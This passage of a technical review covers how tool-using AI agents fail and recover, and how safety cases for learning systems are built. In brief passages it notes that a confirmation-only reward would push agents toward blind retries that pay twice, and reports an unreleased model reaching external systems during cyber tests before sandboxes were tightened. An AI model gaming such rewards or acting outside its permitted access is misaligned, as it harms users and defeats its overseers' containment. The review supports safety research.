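Idempotency prevented duplicates but couldn't establish whether the action had happened. Only the state check did that. The simpler runtimes had no recovery procedure, so by design they could not eventually succeed. Their 34 trials without a duplicate all involved a change of case status that the target accepts only from a particular earlier status, so the target rejected the second request.

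The full runtime handled about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as complete without a saved record, and when Xu made record saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the 100 trials reused 12 cases, so they are much weaker evidence than 100 independent tasks would be.

These remedies work only if the tool supports them, and an agent often can't tell whether it does. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. The protocol's standard annotations let a provider mark a tool as safe to repeat, but they have no field for a request identifier, a status query or a method of undoing an action. About 26 per cent of the tools had no annotations, and the share rose to 47 per cent when one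 publisher that supplied 45 per cent of the sample was excluded. Some tools may have protections that aren't listed in their annotations, but a runtime that relies on the annotations can't use them.

### How agents respond to injected faults

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether agents notice a failed call and whether they still reach the right result. Six models worked on 24 tasks across 1,920 trials, in simulated settings such as file systems and travel booking. Each faulty trial contained one fault. Another language model judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the tool's reply as a problem.

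| Fault | Agent reported a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 per cent | 63.3 per cent |
| Timeout | 91.6 per cent | 59.6 per cent |
| Missing tool | 91.2 per cent | 39.9 per cent |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2 per cent | 59.2 per cent |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8 per cent | 60.4 per cent |

Agents noticed nearly all the faults that produced an error message, but they missed a wrong value in about four cases out of ten. The fault-free row is the baseline for the last column. Two runs without a fault ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time, so only the missing tool clearly made the result worse. Wrong values look almost harmless by this measure because it compares the state of the environment. A wrong value that the agent only reads may corrupt its answer to the user without changing any file or booking.

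Three of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered at about the same rate.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) also varied how long the fault lasted. They built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and ran nine models on each task without a fault and with four kinds of fault. They counted an agent as recovered if it retried successfully, found another route, or stopped when the task had become impossible. The table gives the average recovery rates when the prompt warned the agent that tools might fail.

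| Duration of fault | Visible error | Wrong result without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 81.4 per cent | 27.7 per cent |
| Permanent | 38.1 per cent | 17.6 per cent |

The warning, which also described ways to recover, made a large difference to some models. When tools temporarily returned wrong results, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's task success from 6.75 to 43.25 per cent, compared with 71.25 per cent when there were no faults. Kraishan also tried a prompt that asked two models to check every result, but they noticed problems no more often. The effect of a warning may therefore depend on its wording and on the model, and neither experiment suggests that a prompt is enough.

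Sometimes an agent can discover that a value is wrong only when a later call contradicts it. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that two test runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though the true state became visible in only one of them. If an agent repeats a wrong price it could not check, the test shows little about its ability to detect errors. Testers should record whether the agent could see evidence that the value was wrong.

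*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults with a fixed probability at each tool step, so longer tasks are more likely to contain a fault. At 10 per cent per step, 41 per cent of five-step tasks and 88 per cent of twenty-step tasks contain at least one. Success may therefore drop on longer tasks because they contain more faults, rather than because the agent recovers less well.

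### Success once and success every time

Benchmarks often report the share of tasks that an agent completes in one attempt. Two agents with the same score can differ greatly when they repeat those tasks. For example, one agent might always complete three tasks out of five and never complete the other two, while another has a 60 per cent chance of completing each task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
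| Success in one attempt | 60 per cent | 60 per cent |
| At least one success in five attempts (pass@5) | 60 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Success in all five attempts (pass^5) | 60 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

The last row uses a measure from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For $T$ tasks with success rates $p_t$, it is

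$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2.$$

An agent that always fails also scores 1, so consistency is useful only alongside the success rate. Estimating $p_t$ from a few attempts makes agents look more consistent than they are. With five attempts per task, agent B's measured score would average 0.23, although its true score is 0.04.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research and file-handling tasks, and the checked version of τ-bench has 26 airline customer-service tasks. Outcome consistency was low for all models, even though the researchers turned off random word selection where the provider allowed it. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since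 replaced.

In another part of their study, Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with probability 0.2, using technical failures such as timeouts and authentication errors. Most models kept nearly all of their normal success rate, whereas Zhu and colleagues found large losses. The kinds of fault probably explain much of the difference, since the largest losses in Zhu and colleagues' study came from wrong results without an error message.

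### Training for recovery

Developers can include failed calls in the training data, much as they train robots with random motor faults. According to Kraishan, PALADIN inserts execution errors into recorded tool-use tasks and trains agents to recover from them. These agents had a recovery rate of 89.86 per cent, compared with 23.75 per cent for agents without this training. This is a large gain on the kind of error the training targeted, but it does not show whether agents can handle wrong results that arrive without an error. Zhu and colleagues also cite Fission-GRPO, which uses reinforcement learning to train agents to recover from execution errors.

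The reward has to count side effects as well as completion. In the 50-call example, blind retries raise the share of fully confirmed tasks from 36 to 98 per cent, but they also duplicate an action in 39 per cent of tasks. A reward based only on confirmations would therefore strongly encourage blind retries. A simulator can avoid this by comparing the true final state with the intended one and penalising a second payment.

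Zhu and colleagues found that recovery improved more slowly with model size than performance on ordinary tasks did. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 percentage points in normal task success and 4.88 points in recovery. The sample is too small, and the models differ in too many other ways, to establish a general law, but the result gives developers a reason to train recovery directly.

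### Perturbing the policy itself

The training method of Wang and colleagues perturbs the network that chooses the tool calls, rather than the calls themselves. It addresses changes made to the policy after training. Developers often compress a trained model to make it cheaper to run, either by pruning (removing parts of the network) or by quantization (storing its weights with fewer digits), and the deployed policy then differs from the trained one.

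During training, the method multiplies internal signals in the network's feed-forward layers by random factors close to 1:

$$\tilde h_c = (1+\xi_c)\,h_c, \qquad \xi_c \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_c^2).$$

Here $h_c$ is the signal in channel $c$ and $\sigma_c$ sets the amount of noise. After each update, the method measures how strongly the noise in each channel affects the training objective, and gives sensitive channels less noise in the next round. The experiments used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows success rates on 500 simulated shopping tasks, averaged over three training runs.

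| Change to the trained policy | Ordinary training | Training with controlled noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 per cent | 60.0 per cent |
| Random noise in the channels | 18.7 per cent | 30.1 per cent |
| Randomly switching off 5 per cent of channels | 12.2 per cent | 20.9 per cent |
| Removing 20 per cent of channels | 2.3 per cent | 12.4 per cent |
| Removing 40 per cent of individual feed-forward weights | 42.0 per cent | 50.2 per cent |
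| Storing weights with 6 bits | 45.2 per cent | 55.7 per cent |

Training with the same amount of noise in every channel gave worse results than ordinary training in all six rows. Controlled noise helped in every row, but an agent that succeeds in 12.4 per cent of tasks is still too unreliable to be useful.

The paper's definition of robustness is also weaker than it sounds. A policy counts as robust if its return under a random perturbation rarely falls far below its average return under such perturbations. A policy that always fails when perturbed meets this definition, because its return never falls below that average. Developers who compress a model therefore need to compare its success rate with that of the original, and they need separate tests for failed tool calls.

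### Which stability criteria carry over

Recovery time carries over easily, since testers can count the extra calls an agent needs after a fault. In Kraishan's experiment, a timeout added about half a step on average and a renamed parameter almost two. Zhu and colleagues instead compare the number of calls the agent used, $c$, with the smallest possible number, $c^*$. The cost of a successful recovery is

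$$1-\frac{c^*}{c},$$

and the cost of a failed one is 1. An average cost of 0.5 could mean that every recovery took twice as many calls as necessary, or that half were perfect and half failed, so testers should report failures separately, as with robots.

Limits on harm also carry over, but somebody has to decide how serious each kind of harm is. Rabanser and colleagues give violations of a task's rules a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and calculate safety as

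$$1-P(\text{violation})\times\mathbb{E}[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}].$$

An agent that causes a severe violation in 1 per cent of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that causes a minor violation in 4 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall reliability average so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare, serious harm. A safety case also needs to report severe violations separately from minor ones.

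Some margins need no distance between states because they measure the size of the fault. With one retry per failure, the agent in the 50-call example confirms every call in at least 95 per cent of tasks if at most 3.2 per cent of calls fail. Without retries, the limit is 0.1 per cent. Invariant safe sets don't need a distance either. The rule "No invoice has two payments" divides states into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and testers can check whether the agent ever leaves the acceptable set.

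Lyapunov exponents and input-to-state stability are harder to apply to language-model agents because they compare the sizes of errors. Two databases might differ in one field by a spelling mistake or by the account number for a large payment, and counting the fields that differ treats these errors as equal.

Comparing sequences of actions doesn't solve the problem. Rabanser and colleagues take the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another (the edit distance) and divide it by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose the normal sequence is search, check, pay. An agent that checks before it searches is at a distance of $2/3$, even if the order makes no difference, while an agent that pays twice is at only $1/4$. The measure can show that an agent's behaviour varies, but not whether the variation is dangerous. Testers could design a distance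 around the harm in a particular task, but any stability result would then depend on that choice.

### Safety cases for frontier training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as arguments about deployment. The most capable models can be dangerous before deployment, because a model in training or testing may already have tools that affect real systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. In August 2026 the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightened its models' permissions, network access and sandboxes (the isolated environments in which they run).

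A safety case for a training run can't rely on tests of one fixed policy, because every update changes the weights. Much of its evidence has to be about the limits around the model: which systems its tool calls can reach, whether the sandbox still contains the model when a call has an unexpected effect, and how quickly operators can stop the run.

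## How the safety argument is put together

Stability proofs, fault tests and fallback controllers each cover part of an agent's behaviour. A safety case combines them into one argument that the agent is safe enough to deploy. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators set the safety goals, and the companies that build and run a system choose how to meet them and justify the choice. Britain's offshore oil industry and railways adopted safety cases after major accidents in the late 1980s, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

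### Claims, context, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the drone avoids obstacles in winds of up to 4.5 m/s". The context is the set of conditions under which the claim is meant to hold, such as the arrangement of trees. Evidence is a test result, proof or record that is relevant to the claim.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a safety case also needs an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. In the drone tests by Senczyszyn and colleagues, the evidence was 19 successful flights out of 20 in a 4.5 m/s wind. Using this result to support a safety claim requires arguing that the flights represent real use and that 20 of them are enough. Twenty flights are not enough for any demanding safety target, because the result is compatible with a failure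 rate of up to 22 per cent.

Writers of safety cases sometimes omit the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that goes straight from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

A defeater is a fact that would undo a claim or the support for it. A crash in a light wind would show that the drone claim is false. If the simulated wind was steady and real wind is gusty, the claim may still be true, but the test flights no longer support it. If the test software counted hard landings as safe, the evidence itself is wrong. A thorough safety case lists possible defeaters and addresses each one with further evidence, a narrower claim or an explicit statement of doubt.

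Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The claim to be proved is at the top, and lines connect it to the claims and evidence below.

| Element | Shape | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The drone is acceptably safe for deliveries in this forest |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Winds of up to 4.5 m/s, packages of up to 1 kg |
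| Strategy (how a goal splits into smaller ones) | Parallelogram | Argue separately about take-off, obstacle avoidance and landing |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Results of 3,000 test flights |
| Undeveloped element | Diamond | The landing claim still needs support |

### Bragg and Habli's argument

An early GSN argument for this kind of agent comes from Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* Their top goal is that the system is acceptably safe. The context has to define "acceptably safe", the system and its environment, which includes deciding whose values count. The strategy divides the top goal into four claims:

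1. The system is in a safe configuration.
2. When it learns something and changes its behaviour, it does so without introducing a new hazard.
3. If it cannot change safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
4. The fail-safe state is itself safe, even if the system can do less there.

The second claim is unusual because Bragg and Habli are considering an agent that continues to learn in use. Traditionally, safety engineers predict what could go wrong and build in constraints to prevent it. Bragg and Habli argue that nobody can foresee every failure of a learning system, so the safety argument should rest partly on the system's ability to adapt to conditions its designers did not predict. They also warn that strict constraints on learning might stop an agent from discovering the safest behaviour.

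Evidence for this second claim is hard to get because every change to the weights requires new tests. Developers can avoid most of this difficulty by freezing the weights before deployment. The claim then concerns the process for releasing updates, and developers test each update before use.

The third claim depends on time. Bragg and Habli propose leading indicators, which are warning signs that a system is moving towards danger, unlike lagging indicators such as accident counts. A leading indicator helps only if it leaves enough time to act, and a weakened actuator shortens that time. If the argument treats the fail-safe state separately from the fault, the alarm could therefore come too late.

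Bragg and Habli set out only the argument and leave the evidence for its claims to later work. The open problems they list include how to choose rewards and costs that respect safety limits, and when an agent should hand over control. They give the example of a car that keeps control until its speed and surroundings make a handover to the human driver safe. They also raise the possibility, which they call highly contentious, that a system could update its own safety case as it learns.

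### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case alongside a machine-learning component. It was designed for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Each stage produces evidence and a section of the safety argument, and if a stage fails, the developers may have to return to an earlier one.

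| Stage | What the developers do | What changes for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Describe the system and its surroundings, and decide which safety requirements the component must meet | Nothing |
| 2. Safety requirements | Restate those requirements in terms that engineers can build to | Requirements concern sequences of actions, so they overlap with those of the whole system |
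| 3. Data management | Specify the data for training and testing | A training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan replace fixed datasets |
| 4. Model learning | Train candidate models and select one | The development log must record the reward function |
| 5. Verification | Have an independent team test the model | The team looks for dangerous situations and does not rely on the reward |
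| 6. Deployment | Test the component inside the full system and log its errors | The log must cover sequences of states |

The third stage of AMLAS assesses whether the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. An agent creates much of its own data by acting, so Imrie and colleagues apply these standards to the simulator and the training plan. The simulated sensors should resemble the real ones (relevance), and the simulated motion should be realistic (accuracy). Training should include important situations often enough (balance) and cover the whole operating environment (completeness). Execution failures belong under completeness, because a simulator that carries out every command perfectly leaves out part of what the agent will meet in use.

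The people who verify the policy write their plan independently, and the developers do not see it while they build the system, so they cannot train the policy to pass those particular tests.

### The delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones that could damage the goods. At each step, the policy receives 48 distance readings and chooses a speed for each wheel. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step, whatever it does. The safety requirements are:

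- **SR1:** It reaches the goal before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 60 per cent.
- **SR2:** It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- **SR3:** It hits the obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions.

The developers trained the policy with DDPG, the algorithm that Tessler and colleagues adapted for adversarial training. The policy received a reward for moving closer to the goal, a small penalty for being in an unsafe zone, and a large penalty for a collision. It then ran 1,000 missions with randomly placed objects. The results met all three limits, so the developers passed the policy to the verification team.

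That team ran 500 random missions and another 250 in which the vehicle started only 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used model checking, in which a program calculates the probability of an event in a simplified model of the system. The model was a Markov chain whose states recorded whether the vehicle was travelling, in an unsafe zone, at the goal or in a collision, along with its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The team estimated the probability of each transition from 5,000 trials and analysed the chain with the program PRISM.

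| Measure | Limit | Developers' tests | Random missions | Starts near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached goal with energy left | At least 60 per cent | 60.2 | 60.8 | 57.6 | 60.4 |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collisions | At most 10 per cent | 7.56 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the results of the random missions and the model checking are consistent with the requirements, but that the vehicle fails SR1 and SR2 when it starts near the obstacle. They recommend returning to the third stage to revise the training and test plans, so the vehicle has no finished safety case. The method still worked, because a test aimed at a risky situation revealed a problem that had been hidden by averaging over random tests.

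### Checking the vehicle's evidence

The random missions do not establish SR1. The vehicle reached the goal in 304 of 500, or 60.8 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is

$$0.608 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.608 \times 0.392}{500}},$$

or about 56.5 to 65.1 per cent, which includes rates below the required 60. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58 per cent would do at least this well in about one test series out of nine. If the true rate were 60.8 per cent, it would take roughly 14,000 missions to bring the lower end of the interval up to 60.

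The failure to meet SR1 near the obstacle is also uncertain, because the success rate of 57.6 per cent in 250 missions has an interval of about 51 to 64 per cent. The collision rate was clearly below the limit in the random missions, with an interval of about 3 to 7 per cent. Near the obstacle, the observed rate of 7.6 per cent was also below the limit, but its interval extends to about 11 per cent, so SR3 is unproven there.

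A more basic problem with the evidence for SR2 is that the requirement limits the time the vehicle spends in unsafe zones on each mission, but the tests report only the average over all missions. An average of 15.51 steps is possible even if 74 per cent of missions break the 20-step limit, provided each of those spends 21 steps in the zones and the rest spend none. The average of 23.48 steps near the obstacle does prove that some missions broke the limit. A testable version of SR2 would limit the share of missions that spend more than 20 steps in total in unsafe zones.

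Model checking adds less than it seems to. PRISM's calculation is exact for the chain, but the chain's probabilities come from trials. Because the energy falls by one at every step, each state also fixes how long the mission has lasted. Suppose that 40 of the 5,000 trials reach a particular state and 10 of those collide on the next step. The chain then gives a probability of

$$\frac{40}{5{,}000}\times\frac{10}{40} = \frac{10}{5{,}000}$$

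for that collision, which is just the share of trials in which it happened. Unless the chain groups energy levels together, its 60.4 per cent is therefore the success rate of the 5,000 trials. The interval is 59.0 to 61.8 per cent, which still doesn't establish SR1.

A chain could be more useful for questions about particular situations, such as the risk of a collision from a given distance. But this one leaves out the distance to the goal, so two vehicles in the same state may have very different chances of success.

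The paper also has some errors that a reviewer would need to resolve. The model-checking formulas swap the codes for the goal and a collision, so read literally they require a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions. The reward formula subtracts penalties that are already negative, which would reward collisions. A collision rate of 7.56 per cent cannot come from exactly 1,000 missions, because it would mean 75.6 collisions. The formula errors are probably typographical, since the results make sense under the intended reading, but in a real safety case somebody would have to check the formulas against the code.

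About a third of the random missions ended with neither arrival nor a collision, presumably because the energy ran out. Successful vehicles in the developers' tests had 161 units left on average, so they needed only about 89 steps. Many of the others may therefore have got stuck or wandered rather than narrowly missed the deadline. The recorded state sequences would show which.

None of the reported tests includes an execution failure. If the left wheel delivers only 70 per cent of its commanded speed, equal commands to both wheels make the vehicle curve left, possibly into the obstacle. A late command during a turn could also cause a collision. At most, the results support a claim about the vehicle operating without execution failures in this simulator.

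### A model argument for execution failures

The top claim for an agent that must withstand execution failures could be "The drone is acceptably safe for deliveries in its stated operating domain, including when its actions fail." The context would define the operating domain (the conditions in which the drone may fly), what counts as harm, and how much risk is acceptable. Five claims could support the top claim.

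| Claim | Criterion | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault model is adequate | It includes every credible failure, with limits on size, duration and frequency, and unlisted failures are rare | Hazard analysis, maintenance records and diagnosis of past failures | Two faults occur together, but the model treats each one alone |
| Under the listed faults, the state stays safe or recovers in time | The drone stays in an invariant safe set, or recovers before the next disturbance is likely | A certificate where one is feasible, plus fault tests with different start times | The real drone differs from the model by more than the proof allows |
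| The failure rate is below a stated bound | The upper confidence limit for each fault is below its bound | Independent runs of the final policy with the fault active | Developers chose the policy from many candidates because it passed |
| Under unlisted faults, the fallback acts in time | Detection and switching finish while recovery is still possible | Timed tests with faults that the monitor's designers did not know about | The fallback needs the same broken rotor |
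| The deployed system matches the tested one, and operators monitor it | Weights, software, hardware and timing are the same, and alarms cover the limits of the operating domain | File checks, tests on the real hardware and flight logs | A technician fits a stronger motor, or an update changes the weights |

The second and third claims overlap, but the proof covers states nobody tested, and tests on real hardware include effects the proof's model leaves out. If a test result contradicts the proof, for example because a drone crashes from a state the proof covers, the developers know the model or the software is wrong.

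A simple calculation shows how the claims depend on one another. Suppose that the acceptable risk is 10 crashes in 10,000 flights.

| Kind of flight | Share of flights | Limit on crash rate | Crashes per 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 98.9 per cent | 0.05 per cent | 4.9 |
| Listed fault | 1 per cent | 2 per cent | 2.0 |
| Unlisted fault | 0.1 per cent | 20 per cent | 2.0 |
| All flights | 100 per cent | | 8.9 |

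The drone meets the target under these assumptions. If unlisted faults affect 0.5 per cent of flights instead of 0.1 per cent, they alone cause up to 10 crashes per 10,000 flights, and the total rises to about 17. The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of unlisted faults, which is the least certain number in the table. Testers can't measure this rate by fault injection, because they inject only the faults they have thought of. They can estimate it from flight records, but by the rule of three it takes about 3,000 flights without an unlisted fault to support a figure of 0.1 per cent.

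A new drone has no such records. Its operator could begin by flying it over empty land, where a crash would probably harm nobody, and claim only that this restricted use is safe. The operator can widen the claim as records accumulate. Each unlisted fault that occurs is a defeater for the first claim, so the developers would have to add it to the fault model and test the policy against it.

The same five claims can apply to a language-model agent that pays invoices. Its fault model would include timeouts, lost confirmations and wrong results without an error message. The safe set could be all states in which no invoice has been paid twice, and the fallback could stop the agent and call a human. The fifth claim is harder to support because, as Lee and colleagues point out, AI applications often depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. An operator who cannot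 freeze the model needs at least to detect changes and repeat the tests after each one.

### Other frameworks

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno et al., 2025) presents SAFE-RL, a framework that builds a safety case around questions. Developers must support each answer with evidence. The framework divides three goals (readiness for the real world, risk management and human control) into ten subgoals with 17 questions. One question is whether the system can detect states unlike those in its training.

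Three practitioners tried the framework on drones and small ground vehicles. When asked about detecting unfamiliar states, one said they had no complete answer and were assuming the drone already had some anomaly detection. In answering, the practitioner revealed an assumption that a confident claim might have hidden. Two of the three practitioners also co-wrote the paper, so the trial is weak evidence that the framework works for others. The two questions that the paper prints in full are about whether a safeguard exists, but a safety case would also need to show how quickly and reliably it works.

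In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sivakumar (2024) built a safety case for the Quanser QCar, an existing small autonomous car. The car has to cross a four-way intersection with three other cars, whose drivers reason to different depths about what the others will do. Sivakumar started with a hazard analysis of the kind used in the car industry, which rates each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it, and then applied the scoping, requirements and deployment stages of AMLAS.

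Imrie and colleagues criticise this approach for applying the stages only after the component had been developed. The omitted stages cover data, training and independent verification. A team writing a safety case for a finished policy can still collect new test results, but can no longer influence the fault model used in training. The QCar case is still useful because few complete safety cases are public. Sivakumar notes that companies fear revealing their designs, and that safety cases can be enormous. One for an air traffic control system has more than 500 pages and refers to about 400 other documents.

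The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument of Habli and colleagues has the broadest scope. It has four parts. One weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. Another covers the whole system, including backup equipment and human oversight. A third covers AI models trained for a specific purpose, using AMLAS as the pattern, and the fourth covers general-purpose models.

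One of their examples is a reinforcement learning system that recommends treatments for sepsis. Vasopressors raise blood pressure, so recommending one to a patient whose blood pressure is already high would be dangerous. The safety case has to show how the clinical claim that the system avoids this mistake depends on a technical choice, the penalty for the mistake in training. Execution failures need the same kind of connection. If a drone has a weak rotor, the fault belongs in the argument about the whole drone, and the policy's response to it belongs in the argument about the model. If separate teams write the two arguments, each may assume the other has dealt with the fault.

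Lee and colleagues classify claims, arguments and evidence, and combine them in reusable templates for recurring problems, such as a model that changes over time or a task with no known correct answer. In their classification, a stability certificate is evidence from formal methods and a fault test is empirical evidence. Their case study is a government system that evaluates tenders, so it doesn't test the templates on a physical machine or a reinforcement learning agent. The classification can help a reviewer see which kinds of evidence are missing, but it doesn't determine how large a delay margin a drone needs.

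### What the standards ask

Conventional aviation standards are based on engineers writing down what software should do and then checking that it does it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls DO-178, the standard for airborne software, and DO-200B, which covers aeronautical data, insufficient for AI-based systems. A trained policy gets its behaviour from data and rewards, so written requirements don't explain each of its actions.

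In June 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its *Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, which would extend its guidance to reinforcement learning and highly automated operations with no human present. The consultation closed on 12 August, and the agency still has to consolidate the proposed guidance.

EASA's formal rulemaking proposal of November 2025, NPA 2025-07, sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and the agency plans to extend the framework to reinforcement learning later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

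*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a September conference paper, describes the evidence that EASA expects for AI in general. Developers should test robustness, monitor performance in use, control changes to the system and link all this to the aircraft's safety assessment. The tests should cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions within a declared operating domain. These requirements fit execution failures well, but the paper does not mention closed-loop stability or set values for margins or recovery time. A developer could meet the general request for robustness by testing with noisy sensor data, without testing the effect of delayed commands.

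The US Federal Aviation Administration learns from individual applications and deals with their particular problems as they arise, while the European agency writes general guidance before approving the first systems.

The car industry splits the problem between two standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a steering motor that stops responding. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works but the intended function is inadequate, such as a pedestrian detector that misses people in unusual clothing. Both apply when a learned policy reacts badly to a weak steering motor, because the motor malfunctions and the policy, working as built, adds to the danger. Imrie and colleagues note that functional safety standards have traditionally not addressed the special features of machine-learning software. ISO 21448 gives high-level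 guidance, and developers must work out the details for each system.

General AI standards are even less specific. Dearstyne and colleagues report that ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 standard on managing AI risks, does not specifically address the challenges of reinforcement learning. A developer who follows any of these documents still has to choose the fault model, stability criteria and numerical limits, and defend those choices in the safety case.

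### Confirmation bias and paper safety

People usually build a safety case by starting from the conclusion that the system is safe and collecting support for it. Dearstyne and colleagues warn that affirming claims this way may reinforce bias. The delivery vehicle shows that this can easily happen even with an independent team. The requirement was 60 per cent, and the team counted a test result of 60.8 as compliance. Someone trying to defeat the claim would have asked how often a vehicle below 60 per cent would get the same result.

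A safety case can also become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". Habli and colleagues cite as a warning the review of a 2006 accident in which the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. Text generators may increase the danger, because they can produce documents that look like good safety cases but make false claims. When Sivakumar had GPT-4, a language model from 2023, write safety cases, the results closely resembled the reference versions in meaning but were only moderately accurate.

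Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases for the most capable AI models have bad effects on how developers reason, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that gathering evidence about risk is what a safety case is for, provided that the work begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout development, and not just because test flights do not crash. The reply is a good argument against writing safety cases only at the end of development, but it doesn't remove a company's incentive to interpret borderline results in its own favour.

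Several practices address that incentive more directly. SAFE-RL uses questions where other safety cases use statements, and under AMLAS-RL the developers do not see the verification plan. Listing defeaters requires the writers of a safety case to state what would change their minds. Some researchers also propose a risk case, a separate document presenting the argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that its inventors meant it to replace the safety case rather than accompany it, and that the British Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea.

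Nobody has shown convincingly how well these practices work. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases themselves lack robust evidence of effectiveness, and that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. Researchers could test this by planting known errors in several safety cases, such as an average used in place of a limit or a fallback that needs the broken actuator, and comparing how many errors reviewers find with and without a list of defeaters.
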